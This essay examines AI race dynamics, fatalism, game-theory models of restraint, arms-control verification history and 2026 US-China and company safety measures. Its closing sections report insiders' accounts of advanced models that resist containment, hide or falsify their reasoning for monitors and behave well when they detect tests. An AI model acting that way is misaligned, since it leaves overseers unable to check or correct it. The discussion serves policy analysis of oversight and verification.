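Many warnings don't fit that story, though it would suit the companies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was writing about the danger in 2014, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak more freely. The fearful article in the Oxford experiment also made people more supportive of a pause, which a company racing to build AI is unlikely to want. Ball and O'Sullivan have a stronger point about who gets to propose the remedy. Two equally alarming warnings can lead to opposite policies if one concludes that the public should trust the company giving the warning to build AI and the other concludes that nobody should build it.

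In *Down with AI doom* (2026), Kate Devlin, a professor at King's College London, objects more to the feeling that nobody can resist AI than to predictions of extinction. In a survey by the institute Devlin leads, 70% of people said they would find it difficult or impossible to avoid AI. Devlin thinks this sense of powerlessness is increasing resentment of technology companies, and points to people who are already resisting through copyright lawsuits, marches and letters to their MPs. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) also advises campaigners to move away from stories of inevitable harm. Someone could accept this advice and still agree with Bregman, because the advice is against fatalism rather than pessimism.

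Bregman ends a video version of the argument by asking people to call their representatives, protest, donate and talk to others. Foster (2026), in *Do we really need to panic about AI?*, finds this ludicrous. Foster suggests that it would be insane to respond so passively if armageddon were close, and contrasts this response with that of the anti-fascists who rushed to arm themselves in the Spanish Civil War.

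This line of thought could lead someone to violence, and it wrongly assumes that the size of a danger shows which response will reduce it. If only governments can stop the companies, calling a senator may do more good than something more dramatic, even if the call feels inadequate. Violence could also lose the campaign the public support it needs to get a law passed.

The most direct answer to fatalism is *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (2026) by Rob Wiblin, who works for 80,000 Hours, an organization that advises people on careers that address global problems. He argues that the US government could stop the race to superintelligence without much difficulty if it made this its top priority, because only a few thousand people have the necessary expertise, and the chips come from a handful of factories and sit in huge buildings at known locations. Most people already want AI companies to be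 more careful, he says, and the remaining obstacles are that they don't yet care enough and that governments don't know how they feel.

Wiblin therefore starts with small tasks, such as telling friends and colleagues about one's worries, posting about them online and contacting elected representatives. Talking and posting could show conditional cooperators like Piet that others are worried too. In the carbon tax experiment, however, similar news made people more willing to talk but no more willing to donate.

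It is less certain that politicians would respond. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a study of nearly 1,800 policy questions which found that the wishes of average Americans had almost no independent effect on government policy. It argues that money has less influence once an issue starts to decide elections, as Wiblin hopes AI will. It is easier to find out whether the tasks make frightened people more active. An experiment could give some readers Bregman's warning alone and others the same warning followed by Wiblin's list, then count how many in each group contact their representatives.

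## Distrust between rivals and the belief that AI cannot be stopped

Citizens can press for limits on AI, but a few company heads and the governments of the United States and China would have to accept them. Many of the people in charge say they are worried too, but they carry on partly because they expect that somebody less careful would go ahead if they held back.

### The inevitability argument

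The reasoning usually has four steps:

1. Rivals will build dangerous AI whatever we do.
2. So holding back on our own would not make anyone safer.
3. If someone is going to build it, the most careful developer should get there first.
4. We are the most careful, so we should build it, and quickly.

The argument combines distrust of rivals with a kind of fatalism, the belief that disaster is just as likely even if one party holds back.

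Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, accepts part of this argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Yet in both essays he asks companies to slow down, and in the second he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. So Amodei is close to fatalistic about whether anyone can stop AI, but not about whether developers can make it safe. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. A company that fully accepted the second step of the argument would see little point in that promise.

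### Would rivals build it anyway?

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists valuable technologies that people have held back out of caution. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, an infection that kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries with very different cultures have mostly avoided human cloning without any agreement, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited babies' genes. Useful ideas can also go undeveloped when nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but no one made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

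These cases show that valuable technologies are not always inevitable. They are weaker evidence about AI, because cloning would not help a country win a war or a company earn billions within a few years. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic was boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Karpf agrees that technology tends to follow money, but argues that regulation changes where the money is. Devlin also objects to technological determinism, the idea that technology arrives and society adapts, because it hides the decisions people make along the way.

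Most Americans now want more regulation of AI, which weakens one objection to slowing its development. Grace quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who expected regulation to fail because politicians, voters and businesses all like technological progress.

The first step is also a prediction, and the people making it can affect whether it comes true. Grace points out that if only fear of China keeps the United States from restraining AI, then China could bring about a slowdown by proposing one. Conversely, a leader who announces that stopping is impossible gives every rival a reason to race.

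Wiblin suggests ways the United States might change China's position if China did not already think the race too dangerous. It could share technical evidence of the risks, offer concessions such as looser limits on chip exports, make threats, or, as a last resort, sabotage Chinese projects. Evidence and concessions might reassure China, but threats and sabotage would confirm its suspicions of the United States.

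### What can one party's restraint achieve?

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Grace quotes, wrote that if Google DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's AI researchers would destroy the world perhaps a year later. Grace replies that people who argue this way treat any delay short of forever as worthless. A year gives safety researchers more time, and governments and public opinion can change during that year.

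Suppose that the chance of catastrophe is 30% and that each extra year of safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk. If the leading company held back and this delayed the system by two years, the chance would fall to 24.3%, even if a rival eventually built the same system. There would be little or no gain if the rival were only a week behind, or if nobody used the time well.

Amodei says that a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about dangerous behaviour from models that weak, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. Critics of slowing down reply that computer chips would pile up during a pause, so AI might advance suddenly when it ended. Grace also accepts that if developers can delay for only a limited time, they might do better to save the delay for later. Both points are about when to slow down, and neither shows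 that slowing down would achieve nothing.

The third step, that careful people should get there first, assumes that being careful is enough. If nobody knows how to control a very capable system, it matters little who switches it on. In *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (2023), Grace adds that an ordinary arms race can have a human winner, whereas the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself.

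Even when the danger is modest, racing can be the wrong choice. In one of Grace's models, an unsafe system has a 7% chance of causing doom, and a rival puts everything into speed. If a developer also races, it has an even chance of being first, but the winner's system will be unsafe, so the risk stays at 7%. A developer that works only on safety is certain to lose, but half of its safety work carries over to the rival. If half the safety halves the risk, the chance of doom falls to 3.5%. Working on safety is still the better choice in Grace's full model, which also allows for the rival using its power somewhat worse. The result depends on the rival using the research, which a distrustful developer may doubt.

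Amodei gives another reason for careful companies to stay near the front, which he calls a "race to the top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become more interested in the practice. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Karpf doubts that the firm winning the race should set its pace, however sincere its chief executive may be. Every developer can believe that it is the careful one, and if several do, the argument leads them all to race.

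### Arms race or assurance game

Grace describes the ordinary arms race as a game between two players who each have ten units of wealth. Building weapons costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other has. Each player does better by building, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither built.

AI adds a chance that building destroys everything both players own. Grace works out the case where that chance is 50%, and the table extends the same game to other chances. A positive number means building is the better choice.

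| Chance that building causes disaster | Gain from building if the rival restrains | Gain from building if the rival builds | When restraint is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 8 | Never |
| 30% | 3 | 6 | Never |
| 50% | −1 | 4 | If the rival is more than 80% likely to restrain |
| 70% | −5 | 2 | If the rival is more than 29% likely to restrain |
| 95% | −10 | −0.5 | Always |

When the chance of disaster is between 45% and 90%, each player wants to do whatever the other does. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because both players would hold back if they were sure enough of each other. As in the climate game with six students, pessimism about the danger makes restraint more attractive, while pessimism about the other players makes it less attractive. Grace says the numbers are invented. Human extinction would be a loss far more than ten times the cost of building AI, and a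 larger loss would make restraint worthwhile at lower chances of disaster.

A simpler assurance game shows what inspection can do. These are one side's payoffs, and the other side's are the mirror image.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **We restrain** | 4 | 0 |
| **We race** | 3 | 2 |

If the rival restrains itself with probability t, restraint is worth 4t on average and racing is worth 3t + 2(1 − t), or 2 + t. Restraint is therefore better when 4t > 2 + t, or t > 2/3. Two governments that each put the chance at 60% would both race, and each would take the other's racing as proof that its distrust was justified.

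Now suppose inspectors would discover a cheating rival early enough for the other side to respond, so the payoff for restraining alone rises from 0 to 1.5. Restraint is then worth 4t + 1.5(1 − t), or 1.5 + 2.5t, and the threshold falls to 1/3. Both governments would now hold back, although neither trusts the other more than before. If early discovery also cut the payoff for racing alone from 3 to 2.5, the threshold would fall to 1/4.

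The warning helps only if it leaves time to act. Amodei fears that AI is starting to speed up its own development, a process known as recursive self-improvement. If one side could cheat and build a decisive lead in a month, inspections every six months would leave the other side's payoff from restraining alone close to zero.

### Despair that still recommends effort

Yudkowsky is much gloomier than the heads of the companies. In an April 2022 post about "death with dignity", he put humanity's chance of surviving advanced AI so low that doubling it would only take it "from 0% to 0%". He still told readers to keep working, and proposed that they measure their work by how much it improved humanity's log odds of survival.

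Each doubling of the odds of survival earns one "bit" of dignity, so raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% earns as much as raising it from 40% to 57%. Counting bits is a clever way to stay motivated on the first project, which someone counting percentage points would see almost no reason to bother with. But it doesn't make that project more useful. If what matters is whether people survive, the second is worth about 170 times as much.

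Despair reduced Yudkowsky's effort without ending it. He wrote that he had fought hardest when the chance of survival seemed to be around 50%, and that he was now trying a little less hard. He also warned against defending wild schemes by saying "we're all doomed anyway". A person who makes three convenient assumptions in a row, each with a 10% chance of being true, is planning for a world with a 0.1% chance of existing. He opposed lying to keep people calm, because people who deceive one another can't cooperate if an unexpected opportunity arises.

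The reply *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts the grim forecast for the sake of argument but calls the framing "demotivating and depressing". In card games, "outs" are the cards that could still save a losing hand. The disagreement is partly about temperament, as people may differ in which thoughts keep them working. Yudkowsky's institute later put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, so despair about technical research evidently did not prevent effort on other remedies.

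### How enemies have agreed without trust

Rivals can cooperate through inspection, and also through gestures that a hostile state would not make. The political scientist Andrew Kydd set out the theory behind such gestures in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). In his theory, some states want security and would honour an agreement if their rivals did, while hostile states would exploit any restraint. Both kinds can make friendly speeches, so a gesture reassures a rival only if it gives up more than most hostile states would accept, but no more than a state that wants security would.

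Suppose we think a rival is equally likely to be hostile or security-seeking. It then scraps some weapons without asking for anything in return. If 90% of security-seeking states would do this but only 20% of hostile ones would, the chance that the rival is security-seeking rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or 82%. If security-seeking states show restraint and hostile ones race, that exceeds the two-thirds threshold even without inspectors. A speech that both kinds of state would make equally often leaves the chance at 50%.

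Kydd uses the theory to explain how the Cold War ended. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States. It also withdrew from Afghanistan, and in December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that it would cut its armed forces by half a million without waiting for the West to do the same. The Soviet economy was in trouble, however, so even a hostile government might have made some of these cuts to save money, which makes them weaker evidence of peaceful intentions.

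The INF Treaty relied on inspections rather than goodwill between the United States and the Soviet Union. The two countries exchanged lists of their missiles and where they kept them, and inspectors then checked the lists and watched the missiles being destroyed. Each side could also demand short-notice inspections, up to 20 a year at first, and the host had to get the inspectors to the site within nine hours. American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, in the Urals, and monitored what left it, because the factory still made a permitted missile whose first stage resembled that of a banned one. Soviet inspectors did the same at a factory in Utah.

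The treaty was also easy to check because it banned a whole class of weapon. After the deadline for destroying them, finding one missile was enough to prove a violation, whereas inspectors enforcing a limit of 500 would have to find 501.

### How such agreements fail

The INF inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned ground-launched cruise missile. In 2018 Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, said Russia had disguised the programme by testing the missile at long range from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed, and at shorter range from a mobile one. Russia denied any violation and accused the United States of installing launchers in Romania that could fire banned missiles. The United States left the treaty in August 2019. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, was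 free to build missiles that the United States could not build under the treaty.

Inspectors at Votkinsk might not have caught a cruise missile made at another factory, so blaming the end of inspections would be too simple. The treaty still shows that verification has to keep up with new technology and new rivals. It also shows that detecting a violation does not always stop it. The United States believed it had caught Russia cheating, but tried for five years to change Russia's behaviour and failed.

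Agreements without any verification can do worse. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned germ weapons but included no routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. When anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, officials blamed bad meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

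### The United States and China in 2026

Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington in late September 2026, and the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for it. Neither quoted passage commits anyone to limit what they build.

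Trump has sounded less worried about AI than Xi. According to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said that it must develop under human control. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

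Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

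Most of these are weak signals by Kydd's standard, because a government that intended to race could have said the same things. The incident channel is more useful because, if a runaway AI system attacked computers in both countries, a quick explanation could stop either government from mistaking it for an attack by the other. But the channel gives no warning of a secret project unless the country running the project chooses to report it.

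Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its limits on chip exports. These aims conflict to some extent. Export limits make American restraint less risky, because they preserve a lead that would give the United States more time to respond if China cheated, but China may see them as an attempt to win.

### Outside evaluators and company promises

Companies face the same problem as states. In 2022 Grace guessed that persuading the ten most relevant heads of AI labs would bring a decent slowdown. Four years later some of them have said they are persuaded, though the results have been modest. Karpf notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably to Amodei's September essay.

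On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord at the White House. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Kanchwala (2026) writes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it creates no legally binding rules. Basu (2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

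Anthropic has since gone further on its own. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

A six-week delay in a close race looks like the kind of costly gesture Kydd describes, but Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Investors may have had other reasons to buy, but if promises of caution raise a company's value, a careless company would also have reason to make them. Rivals therefore need to know whether Anthropic keeps its word.

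Amodei proposes placing outside evaluators inside the companies, with much the same access as employees. They would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both how it trains its models and the finished products. He compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Anthropic has committed to this and wants governments to require it of other companies.

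Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, have this access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can insist on narrow redactions. OpenAI has agreed to admit four organisations. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), it reserves the right to redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

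Letting evaluators in is a more convincing signal than a promise, because a company with something to hide has more to lose from it. But it is weaker than the INF inspections in that the evaluators depend on the companies for access, whereas Soviet inspectors answered to Moscow. A company that admitted evaluators voluntarily may be able to send them away. The evaluators could reassure the American public and perhaps other American companies, but China would have little reason to rely on an American nonprofit that American companies had invited in.

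### Gloom inside the companies

Many people who build AI now doubt that their employers can control it. Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They said that both companies had models far more powerful than those on sale, and that these models had proved difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. They also said that many employees no longer believed anyone could release the models safely. One researcher expected that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

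Only some of this pessimism is fatalism. Some insiders think researchers can fix the problem. Others want companies to stop training new models, a demand that makes sense only if stopping would help. Employees also told Mills they feared executives would put profits before safety. They resemble Ines, except that they help build what they fear. The inevitability argument may help explain why they stay, though Mills doesn't report how many accept it.

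The story has many sources by news standards, but they are a tiny fraction of the two companies' thousands of employees, and worried people have more reason than contented ones to talk to a reporter. The companies did not dismiss the concerns. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

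Some insiders want to keep the most capable models for use inside the companies. That would protect the public from misuse, but as Anthropic told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It would also increase distrust between rivals, because competitors and foreign governments can test a model that is on sale but can only guess what an internal one can do. Worried employees can reduce that uncertainty by speaking out, since a secret project needs many people to stay quiet. Laws that protect whistleblowers could make cheating harder to hide, at least in countries where employees dare to speak.

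### What outsiders can check

An agreement on AI could limit several different things, and some are much easier to check than others.

| What an agreement might limit | How outsiders could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The number of advanced chips | Factory and sales records, counts at known sites | Smuggled or hidden chips |
| The size of data centres | Satellite images, electricity use | Reveals how big a site is, not what it computes |
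| A pause in training | Resident evaluators, computer logs | The developer could train a model elsewhere |
| How dangerous a model is | Tests before release or internal use | The model may behave well because it detects the test |
| Better training methods | No reliable way yet | Ideas leave almost no physical trace |

The first two rows resemble traditional arms control. Because so few factories make the chips, inspectors could count chips much as they once counted missiles, and a sudden large purchase would give early warning.

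Finding out what the chips are doing is harder, because the same machines can train a dangerous new model or answer millions of customers' questions. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of the models they train, which inspectors could compare with the developer's account of the training. The scheme would have to protect trade secrets and resist tampering by a government that owns the chips. Amodei's proposal to slow AI without halting it would make inspection harder still. Inspectors would have to tell permitted training from forbidden training, just as they would have to tell permitted missiles from forbidden ones under a limit of 500. Under a complete ban on large training runs, any such run would be a violation.

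Nobody can yet verify that a very capable model is safe. Developers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but Mills's sources say the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them. So a government could let inspectors into every data centre and still be unable to prove to a rival, or to itself, that the model inside would do what its makers intended.

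Counting chips would also miss stolen or copied models. Unlike a missile, a finished model is a file that someone can copy in secret, and running it takes far fewer chips than training it did. Rivals who want to rely on inspection therefore have more to gain from an agreement that takes effect before anyone trains the most dangerous models.
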